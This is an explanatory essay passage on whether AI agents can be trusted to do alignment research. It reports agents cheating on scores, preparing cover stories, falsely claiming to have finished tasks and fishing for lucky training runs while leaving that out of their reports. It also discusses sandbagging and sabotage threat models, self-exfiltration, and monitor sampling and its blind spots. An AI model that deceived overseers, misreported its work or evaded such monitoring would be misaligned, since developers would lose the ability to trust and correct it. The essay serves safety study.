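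Those eight cases matter more than the reruns, because an agent that prepares a cover story is trying to deceive the people it works for. They also make the 2.4 percent figure harder to interpret, because the monitor relies partly on agents writing down what they intend to do. Anthropic says it is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

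People also find the agents' work hard to read. Researchers at Arcadia Impact had earlier examined three of their own automated alignment projects. They reported in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* that each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon, and that people who read them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated brazenly, and the researchers found it hard to predict when. The short papers in Chen and colleagues' system are a sensible response, since a person can read one in a few minutes and a monitor has already compared it with the code.

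### Faults that nobody has a test for

Chen and colleagues list three ways this approach could fail. The first is that a fault may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves the agents nothing to improve. It may have seemed too minor to measure in weaker models and become dangerous only in stronger ones. Yudkowsky made a similar prediction in 2022. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the record of earlier generations to forecast which faults the next one will have. That might work for faults that grow gradually, but the model cannot learn much from past generations about a fault that none of them had.

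The second is that feedback may become slow. Half an hour of training was enough here, but some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing 150 methods in a weekend would then be impossible. As a partial remedy, Chen and colleagues propose training models to predict which experiments are worth running.

The third is that the research agents themselves may cheat more skilfully. Chen and colleagues say that their agents did not try hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder to raise its score might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs. Chen and colleagues suggest using the same kind of agents to find better ways to monitor agents, but that would help only if people could trust the results.

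*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* was later revised to make more careful claims. The new title drops "Reliably" and specifies that the failures are "well-characterized", though the numbers in the paper stayed the same. The first version also said that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. The revised version omits this claim, and rightly, because fallible humans chose the benchmarks.

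frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, makes a similar point about all research that consists of raising a number, and adds that some questions are hard to turn into a number at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. But frmsaul draws a hopeful conclusion from this. If agents take over the tasks that have scores, researchers will have more time for the ones that don't, and frmsaul wants people to build more benchmarks for safety research so that AI systems improve at it as quickly as they improve at building more capable AI.

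## Whether AI research help can be trusted where no score decides the result

As frmsaul pointed out, it is hard to put a number on whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Somebody has to read the research and decide whether to believe it, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how well people can do that. Yudkowsky argues in item 30 that people cannot check an AI output good enough to save the world. Christiano answers in the nineteenth disagreement on his own 2022 list that this is probably wrong, because checking a result is far easier than producing one in almost every field.

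### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is Christiano's best case. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof mechanically. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. People had failed to find this proof themselves, but to confirm it they only had to make sure that the statement Lean checked was really the conjecture.

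Such a proof would have to pass the same check even if a hostile AI wrote it, so people could use it without trusting the AI.

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of Lean. To check mechanically that a certain model will never deceive its developers, for example, someone would first have to define deception mathematically, and then describe the model and every situation it might meet. Nobody knows how to do that. An AI might prove a theorem about a simplified version of the world, but Lean cannot check whether the simplification leaves out something important.

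Christiano's argument doesn't depend on a proof checker, though. Biologists and engineers mostly work without one and still find it easier to judge a colleague's result than to produce it, often because they can run another experiment. For alignment, then, a lot depends on whether people can safely run the experiments that would expose a wrong result.

### What a safety assessment involves

Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving doubt that AI research help can be trusted where no score decides the result. They wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* at the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026. Irving debated Yudkowsky that August, so one can evidently worry about checking AI research without sharing Yudkowsky's pessimism.

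They start from Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, have no such criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't specify how they know.

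Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. If people's mistakes were random, a developer could ask more people and take the majority view, but this does not help when most people make the same mistake. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and polling more of them would have produced the same wrong answer.

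Alignment research involves more tasks that no score can settle than research on making AI more capable. Researchers who want a more capable model can train one, run a benchmark and see whether the score rose. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do something terrible if it had the chance, but they cannot safely give it one. They have to measure stand-ins, such as its answers on honesty tests or patterns inside its network, and then judge how much these reveal about what it would do. Even work that looks clear-cut can depend on fuzzy judgements. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, build the scenarios and interpret the transcripts.

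In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people and copies of one AI agent study how to align the next, slightly more capable agent. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is reassuring enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which helps to assess its own successor. The assessment therefore also has to cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research.

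Bowkis and colleagues worry that such a plan could fail even with honest agents and diligent people, because they could still produce a convincing assessment that is wrong. They set aside the possibilities that the agents sabotage the plan or that nobody finds a way to align the next model. If nobody finds a way, the developer at least knows that and can stop.

### Why people may miss an AI's errors

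Human researchers make systematic errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that an AI's errors will be harder to find.

The most important is probably optimisation pressure. Developers train AI systems on human approval far more intensively than anyone trains a human researcher, and this removes the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 90 of the wrong ones. The 910 results that pass include 10 errors, or about 1 percent. The developer then trains the agents to avoid rejection. Reviewers will pass all 1,000 results whether the agents learn to get those 90 cases right or to make the same errors in ways that reviewers miss. In the first case 10 results will be wrong, and in the second 100 will be. The reviewers cannot tell which has happened, because they find nothing to reject in either case.

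AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers miss because people seldom make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. But strange errors can also be easier to spot, which weakens this concern.

Some solutions for superhuman AI may depend on arguments that no person can follow, because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from huge amounts of data. This is the closest of the five to item 30 and the hardest to test today.

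The last two reasons concern many results taken together. First, agents that share the same network and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, and the agents in the April and August experiments did tend to settle on similar ideas. Second, agents produce so much research that reviewers may rush, and the more studies there are, the harder it is to see which depend on the same assumption.

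These reasons are mostly predictions. The errors documented so far are often blatant. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time. In 29 percent of similar tests, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished the task. Testers could measure these rates because they could easily tell that the tasks had not been solved. The same behavior would be more dangerous on a question whose answer nobody knows.

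### Five studies with the same flaw

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study behind it reports its own uncertainty correctly. Suppose that five studies each conclude that a new model is safe, and that each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03 percent.

Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all five studies share a flaw that makes every one of them wrong. For example, they might all use scenarios that the model recognises as tests. Without the shared flaw, each study can still be wrong for reasons of its own. If each study's total chance of error is to stay at 20 percent, this separate chance, p, has to satisfy

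0.1 + 0.9 × p = 0.2

which makes p about 0.11. The chance that all five studies are wrong is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11⁵ ≈ 0.10, or about 10 percent.

This is about 300 times the earlier figure, although no single study has become less reliable. More studies of the same kind would not help. With ten studies, the chance that all are wrong would fall to about one in ten million if their errors were independent, but would stay at 10 percent if they shared the flaw. An AI workforce that can write a thousand such studies could make people much more confident without making the model any safer.

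The 10 percent is itself a fuzzy judgement, since nobody can measure the chance of a flaw that nobody has thought of. But the argument does not depend much on the exact number. With even a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw, it is about 30 times more likely that all five studies are wrong than if their errors were independent.

Engineers in other safety-critical fields face the same problem, and some draw diagrams of which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help, but the diagrams can show only the dependencies that somebody has noticed. They also consider having an agent pick out a few key studies so that people have less to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent to pick the right ones. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study based on the assumption that it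 couldn't would become unreliable at once.

Human researchers share assumptions too, and friends who trained in the same laboratory may be less independent than AI agents from different companies. A developer could lower the risk by mixing models and methods, though most large models have learned from much of the same text.

### Whether people can correct the mistake later

Scientists have often been wrong and recovered. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led physicists to give up the aether, and nobody had been harmed in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot count on recovering this way, because a developer who wrongly believes an AI is safe may deploy it, and it may cause a catastrophe before anyone finds the error.

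This is Yudkowsky's argument that developers get only one try, applied to research. It does not hold for today's models, because developers regularly find faults after releasing a model, fix them in the next one, and learn which tests gave false reassurance. At some level of ability a mistake would become irreversible, but nobody knows which level, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much developers will have learned by then.

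If people cannot fix mistakes afterwards, the agents have to do the fuzzy work well the first time. A developer might train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. For example, it could train them to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping they learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agents will learn to predict the wrong thing. The developer also cannot measure whether the skill carried over unless it can judge the harder task.

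The other approach is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone, often by breaking it into smaller questions. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue over a claim until a person has only one narrow point to settle. This works best when the point has a clear answer, but a person might still have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the next real model. Someone then has to combine many such answers into one estimate, and Bowkis and colleagues say that no existing method does this properly when the answers depend on one another.

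### Carlsmith's more hopeful view

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had proposed a way to avoid much of this a year earlier. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they have to interpret results, but they can make predictions and run more experiments, or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue. Relativity was a conceptual achievement, but it counts as normal science here because physicists could test it.

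Carlsmith regards much of alignment as normal science. For example, when researchers discovered that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated ways, others could repeat the experiment and try to explain the result. People have a good record of judging this kind of work, so he expects they can also judge it when AI systems do it. He is much less confident that they can judge conceptual alignment research, which includes identifying new dangers and planning an overall strategy.

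His main proposal is to use the empirical work to improve the conceptual work. If AI systems could do empirical alignment research as well as the best people, developers could have them run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation itself. One experiment might keep some recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reach them. Another might plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them. Because researchers would know the right answers in all these experiments, they could find out which checking methods work.

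This partly answers Bowkis and colleagues, because it makes a vague worry about human judgement measurable. But a method that works on string theory might not work on a safety assessment, and nobody could confirm that it had. Carlsmith also grants that judging the safety of even the first human-level AI researcher is partly a conceptual task, since somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate. Bowkis and colleagues see the same task as the most difficult part. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do it for that first system without much AI help, and he wants AI to help with what comes later.

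He also points out that people rarely judge a piece of work without considering who produced it. A detective believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because most suspects could not invent one. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. Reviewers therefore need much stronger checks on an AI that might be scheming than on one they know is trying to do honest work.

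### Can models judge arguments and research plans?

Two Anthropic-supported projects in August 2026 measured how well AI systems do the kind of thinking that Carlsmith worries about. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) combines three tests into one score. In the largest test, a model rates the quality of 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, where 0 means random guessing. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a model with excellent judgement would score only about 91, because the human ratings it must match are noisy. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024.

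The researcher Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments, and others independently rated some of them. The raters agreed more with one another than with the models. A model that got a top score would have learned to judge arguments as this small group of experts does, including any mistakes they share.

One of the other tests avoids this problem by measuring whether a model contradicts itself. For example, a model should never rate two claims as more likely to be true together than either one is alone. If it does, people can tell it has made a mistake without knowing the right answer. However, even a perfectly consistent model can be wrong.

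In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested the ability to choose between research proposals, which an automated alignment researcher would need constantly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them. At first, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only about 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement between researchers from different pairs rose to 68 percent on the judgements they felt confident about. Agreement was 77 percent on the 92 comparisons kept in the end, in which the two proposals had clearly different scores.

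The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in about 55 of the 92 comparisons (60 percent). Guessing would match about 46, give or take 5. Opus 5, which leads the conceptual reasoning index, did about as well as chance. With so few comparisons this might be bad luck, but it suggests that a model can judge philosophical arguments well without judging research plans well. This matters to anyone who hopes that judgement will carry over from tasks people can grade to tasks they can't.

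The 53 percent figure is also a problem for Christiano's argument, because experts who disagree this often about proposals in their own field do not seem to find checking easy. But judging a proposal means predicting the results of a plan nobody has carried out, and people should agree more about finished experiments. Some of the disagreements also arose only because somebody had misread the text, and a conversation resolved them.

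In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026, so the results didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the proposals. The models often chose the same broad directions as the researchers but fell far behind on specific approaches. This comparison shows how well models anticipate a field rather than how good their ideas are, since a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly.

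### Agents on open-ended research

Carlsmith's plan first requires AI systems that can do empirical research as well as the best human researchers, including the parts where no score decides the result. Kirgis and colleagues tested directly whether agents could do this, and how the agents failed is more informative than the rejections alone.

Kirgis and colleagues had the original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, judge the agents' papers, a method they call a shadow evaluation. They did not want to rely on ordinary peer review because it is too erratic. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

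One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. The original researchers gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to their own, but the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up when the results were poor. In the study of personalities, the agent had planned to explore for up to 42 hours but settled on one approach after about five.

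The agent working on data detection tried several signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this a "huge leap". The experiments may have been sound, and the agent reported the failures honestly, but the results did not support its conclusion. An agent could make the same mistake in alignment by trying six ways to make a model misbehave, failing, and concluding that the model is safe.

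Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators who study AI closely to predict the outcome. Most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but nearly all expected them to get stuck on technical errors, which the agents handled well.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. No human team tried the same question with only six days, so it is unclear how well people would have done. Some of the lead researchers also openly doubt that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they had a lot of freedom in designing and interpreting the study. But when they repeated one of the tasks with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way.

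In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, gave agents an open-ended problem that still had a score. They chose a training technique that humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then gave two models that had never seen the technique 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent something comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved about 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

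That comparison is harsh, because Owen and Bye chose a human idea that had already succeeded. Most ideas people try also fail, and another human team with the same budget might not have matched it either. But a lack of ideas was not the agents' only difficulty, because newer models that seemed to remember the technique from their training still could not fully reproduce its results.

The agents' reports are more worrying. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described the agents' techniques at length without making clear that the techniques had little effect or came from earlier work. A reader who trusted the reports would have believed that the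 agents had made a discovery.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence did not support. Five times, a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught it each time. Both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol, which honestly reported a failure to Kirgis and colleagues but exaggerated its success to Owen and Bye. The tasks differed in many ways, but one plausible explanation is that Owen and Bye gave it a number to beat. If so, a developer cannot assume that an agent will report honestly on one project because it did so on another.

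By contrast, Sherburn (2026) found in *TasteVal* that the best model did better than experts on a test of choosing good experiments, which seems to be a fuzzy skill. The test used eight unpublished tasks typical of research at leading AI companies. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model. The test measures taste by how efficiently a model uses computing power, so a model that reaches an expert's score with half the computing power counts as having twice the expert's taste.

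Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt at each, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The comparison was demanding because at least two of the 24 experts had tried each task and only the best attempt counted. But with so few tasks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4.

The reported rate of progress depends on the measure. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have taken more than fourteen months to double, with no sign of speeding up. Both can be true if extra computing power adds little to the score. For instance, if doubling the computing power raised a score by only two points, a model that scored 2.4 points higher with the same computing power would look 2.3 times as efficient.

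*TasteVal* and the shadow evaluations conflict less than they first seem to, because their tasks differed. Sherburn gave the models a fixed problem and a score, so they only had to find the best way to reach a defined goal. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had to decide what would count as an answer and when their evidence was good enough, and they made those decisions badly. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models in the other two studies and might do better on open-ended questions. For alignment, Sherburn's result is encouraging for problems like those in the April and August experiments, but it is only indirect evidence about safety assessments.

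Ordinary research work falls somewhere in between. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI systems tasks from their own organisation, such as planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models met about 65 percent of the requirements on average. How useful their work is depends on how easily a person can find and fix the requirements they missed.

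### What reviewers can see

AI reviewers might make up for some of this. In the shadow evaluations, the agents could send their drafts to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found.

| What the original researchers criticised | What the AI reviewer had written |
|---|---|
| The main personality traits looked hand-picked. | The traits were hand-picked and made the task as easy as possible. |
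| One of the measures might be circular. | A fixed list of words might measure the topic instead of wordiness. |
| A few failed signals do not show that none exists. | Six failed statistics do not establish that there is no advantage. |
| The writing hid what the agent had done. | One long, hedged passage argued with imaginary reviewers. |

This gives some support to Leike's hope that people with AI assistance could judge research they would struggle to judge alone. But the AI reviewer listed the fatal objections among many trivial ones, and the agents treated them alike. It also usually called the papers weak rejects when the experts thought they were nowhere near acceptable. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its praise in their final reports. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the first reviewer recognises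 good research or just rejects everything.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks that people can still do much of this checking themselves. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from late 2025, he writes that developers can understand what current models are doing "by directly reviewing it". They sometimes use AI to read transcripts, but only because there is so much text. The misaligned models found so far are also easy to recognise, since they tend to write down their bad intentions.

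The evidence from 2026 mostly fits this. Owen and Bye caught the repeated training runs by reading transcripts, and Anthropic's monitors found most of the August agents' cheating in much the same way. But reviewers can't tell from a transcript whether an agent's conclusion is true. They could read every step of an honest safety study and still not know whether its tests measure the right thing.

Hubinger expects direct review to get harder as models become more capable and better at hiding misalignment. He hopes interpretability will help, because a model that learns to behave well during tests may not learn to avoid thinking about the tests. He supports using AI to automate alignment research, but he wants people to keep working on the hardest problems themselves. Otherwise, he argues, they will not know what they are automating and cannot give the AI useful feedback.

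Bowkis and colleagues propose planting errors to measure how good the reviewers are. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would look for them with AI assistance. If the collection included sound papers, the test would also measure how often reviewers reject good work.

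## Whether the AI systems that helped were weak and safe

A test with planted errors would show how well the reviewers catch them, but not whether the agents were safe to use. The 2022 claim is about AI systems that are safe because they are weak. A system capable of serious harm may also be harmless because it has no inclination to cause it, or because people watch it closely enough to stop it.

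A harmless helper counts against item 7 only if it was harmless because it was weak. If it was harmless because it had good dispositions, somebody had already aligned it at least partly, and in item 9 Yudkowsky allows that an aligned system could be useful. A supervised helper is a mixed case. Supervision works only if the system isn't much stronger or cleverer than its supervisors, so the system is safe partly because it is weak. But somebody has to keep watching it, as with Yudkowsky's nuclear core, so it isn't passively safe.

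### How dangerous the research models were

Three Claude models did most of the work in the April and August experiments. Opus 4.6 invented the weak-to-strong methods, Opus 4.8 searched for ways to fix the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. One of Yudkowsky's examples of a lethal system is an AI that can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. Developers can test part of that ability directly, and these models fell far short of it.

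ExploitBench, for instance, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how close it gets to an attack that takes full control. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reports that, with safeguards turned off, Sonnet 5 completed no attacks, Opus 4.8 completed two, and Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, completed 132. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 describes a similar test on Firefox, in which Opus 4.8 built a working attack in 8.8 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview, a stronger model from April, did so in 70.8 percent.

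The research models were still fairly capable, though. The Firefox test starts from browser crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ranked Opus 4.6 second at attacking a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Only Mythos Preview did better, completing the task in three of ten attempts.

Opus 4.6 was also useful even though it couldn't replace a researcher. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff, and their median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity. None thought it could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

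### What Anthropic's risk ratings rest on

A misaligned research agent could do more damage by tampering with its assigned work than by attacking browsers. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 considers whether the model might do this in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible", and its argument is roughly as follows.

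1. Similar earlier models showed no sign of hidden dangerous goals in wide use, and Anthropic's training gives a model little reason to develop them.
2. Tests, records of real use and interpretability work found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 makes too many careless mistakes to have hidden such goals from all those checks.
4. If it tried to sabotage something anyway, it would struggle to plan in secret, so monitoring would probably catch it.

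Steps 1 and 2 are about what the model is inclined to do, and steps 3 and 4 are about its weakness. Anthropic wrote that the model's limited abilities play a "central role" in many of the company's arguments, usually because they make simple monitoring good enough. Anthropic (2025) had reasoned similarly about Opus 4, which it judged unable to carry out complex sabotage reliably.

The AI systems' most important weakness was that they were bad at deception. In one test, researchers told Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden task while appearing to work only on an innocent one, and it succeeded 18 percent of the time. A plot that needed three such successes in a row would work about 0.6 percent of the time (0.18³) if each attempt were independent.

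Anthropic's monitoring was fairly light. An automatic monitor read at least a tenth of most employees' requests to the company's coding agent. Such a sample would miss a sabotage attempt involving one request up to 90 percent of the time, but would miss all the requests in an attempt involving 20 at most about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). Reading a request helps only if the monitor can recognise sabotage, so Anthropic rated its protections separately for each kind of sabotage.

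| What Opus 4.6 might do | What it would take | Protection from the model's dispositions | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do safety research badly on purpose | Many simple acts | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotage a few important safety experiments | A few complex acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poison the training data of later models | A moderate number of moderately complex acts | Strong | Moderate |
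| Copy itself to an outside computer | A few complex acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company | A moderate number of complex acts | Moderate | Weak |

The most relevant risk in automated alignment research is that a model does safety research badly on purpose, and weakness protects least against this risk. A model doesn't have to be very capable to write buggy code, pursue unpromising ideas or draw a wrong conclusion. These look like honest mistakes, and the model may not need to write down any reasoning that would show they were deliberate. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its belief that Opus 4.6 had no tendency to sabotage research in this way.

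Anthropic also pointed out that people still took part in every critical step of its safety research, so deliberately bad work by the AI would probably at most quadruple the time a particular experiment takes. But Anthropic expected this protection to weaken as it developed automated agents for safety research, and two months later it published the weak-to-strong experiment, which used such agents.

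Those agents recovered 0.97 of the gap on the chatbot data, so they cannot have held back much there. But on a question with no score, nobody would know what an honest effort would have found.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument and agreed with the overall rating. It was less convinced that Anthropic's tests would have detected misalignment, partly because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour found in other ways. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use is sensible evidence when a model's failures are survivable, but nobody could safely collect that evidence for a model whose first failure might be fatal.

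### Sonnet 5 as the best example of a weak helper

Anthropic judged its next helpers mostly by comparing them with Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model the company had released, but also riskier than any before it because it was more capable and worked with less supervision. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out any form of sabotage just by limiting the model's access. Its confidence that the model would not deliberately do safety research badly fell from strong to moderate.

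Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 added no significant risk because it was less capable than Mythos Preview and about as well aligned. The company reached much the same conclusion about Sonnet 5, although Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than its stronger recent models. Anthropic was reassured mainly because Sonnet 5 was less capable than those models and almost never completed a hidden task unnoticed.

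Sonnet 5 is therefore the clearest example of a system that was safe largely because it was weak. It also did the most striking work of the August experiment, training a model slightly more capable than itself. This makes it the strongest candidate in the 2026 record for a passively safe system doing valuable alignment research. But its help was not decisive, since Anthropic's own training did slightly better. And a low risk rating for a model that people monitor does not quite show that the model would be harmless whatever its goals.

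Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, has published a similar judgement about stronger models. It considered models at the level of Mythos unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even before looking at alignment test results. If that is right, the weaker models used in the research were further from being lethal, at least individually.

### Models near the limit

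By the end of 2026, the strongest models were much harder to call weak. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability. The company defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

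Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra did reach that level. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, where Sonnet 5 never completed an attack. It also found exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself, including previously unknown ones.

Other tests, on real software and hardware, show a clear improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

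An AI that can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself has at least part of the ability in Yudkowsky's example. It would still have to break into enough computers, keep control of them and use them to train a smarter system, and nobody has shown that Astra could do that. But OpenAI now relies on monitoring and on training the model to refuse, rather than on the model's weakness, to keep people safe from its cyber abilities. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber tasks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

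In June, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as very low. By August, it had raised its general risk estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than its best Mythos model and that it did not plan to release.

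The stronger a model is, the more its safety depends on its dispositions, and these are not perfect. Mythos Preview sometimes got around technical obstacles by ignoring instructions, even when this could cause damage. It was usually open about doing so. In Anthropic's monitoring, the model was dishonest about such actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than two of every million outputs.

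Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model may behave well for that reason alone. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety.

If models like these do alignment research without causing harm, that would be good news, but it wouldn't refute item 7. It would show that developers can align or supervise a dangerous system well enough to use it, at least for a while.

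### Whether a team of weak agents is also safe

Developers usually rate models one at a time, but plans for automated research involve teams of them. In both the April and August experiments, the agents shared a forum, where bad habits could spread as well as good ideas.

A low rate of cheating among single agents is therefore less reassuring than it looks. If each of nine agents has a 2 percent chance of cheating on its own, the chance that at least one cheats is about 17 percent (1 − 0.98⁹), and the others may copy it. The agents in the two experiments sometimes cheated, but neither experiment measured whether they had learned it from one another.

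In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that misalignment could not easily spread unnoticed from one copy of the model to hundreds, because the copies communicate in plain text that people and monitors can read. Somebody would probably notice a strange message or a complicated plot that passed through many copies over several days. This is a good argument about plots, but a shortcut that everyone on a team has accepted may not look strange to anyone.

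Cheating on a score is very different from trying to take over, and agents could copy one another without sharing a hidden goal. The danger for alignment research is the more ordinary one that a team might settle on a bad way of measuring safety, and its members' agreement would look like confirmation.

### Rogero's case against a safe middle range

Joe Rogero, who writes about AI risk, argued in October 2025 that AI systems could not stay both weak and useful enough for long. He was responding to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, about AI systems that surpass top human experts in AI research, safety research and philosophy, and that do what their developers want.

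Rogero thinks such abilities might be enough to take over the world, given how fast AI systems work and how many copies can run at once. He argues that even a weaker system, if it could solve alignment, would also be able to ask why it should.

He reasons that instructions always contain conflicts and gaps, so a capable system has to work out how to reconcile competing aims. A system that is good at this should be able to examine its own aims too. An AI doing alignment research would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what AI systems really want, so it would very probably notice if its own goals differed from its developers'.

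Rogero allows that some level of ability may let an AI solve alignment without letting it defeat humanity or design a successor that could. He thinks developers could not reliably aim for such a narrow range with current tools, and that they would race past it even if they reached it. He considers "smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to successfully rebel" an unstable combination at best, and one that may be impossible.

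However, an AI system that notices it has different goals will not necessarily refuse to work. Another participant in the discussion said that people might get useful research out of AI systems that knew they were misaligned, as long as the systems could not get away with anything worse. Rogero replied that he suspected any AI able to solve alignment could also escape such controls.

### Greenblatt's reply and the meaning of "aligned"

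Greenblatt largely accepts that a fully automated alignment researcher would not be passively safe. He says that if people handed over all safety work to AI systems, those systems would be able to take over almost by definition. He wants people to align systems that are only just capable enough for the handoff, rather than rely on those systems being weak. He thinks aligning them may be much easier than aligning a vastly superhuman AI directly.

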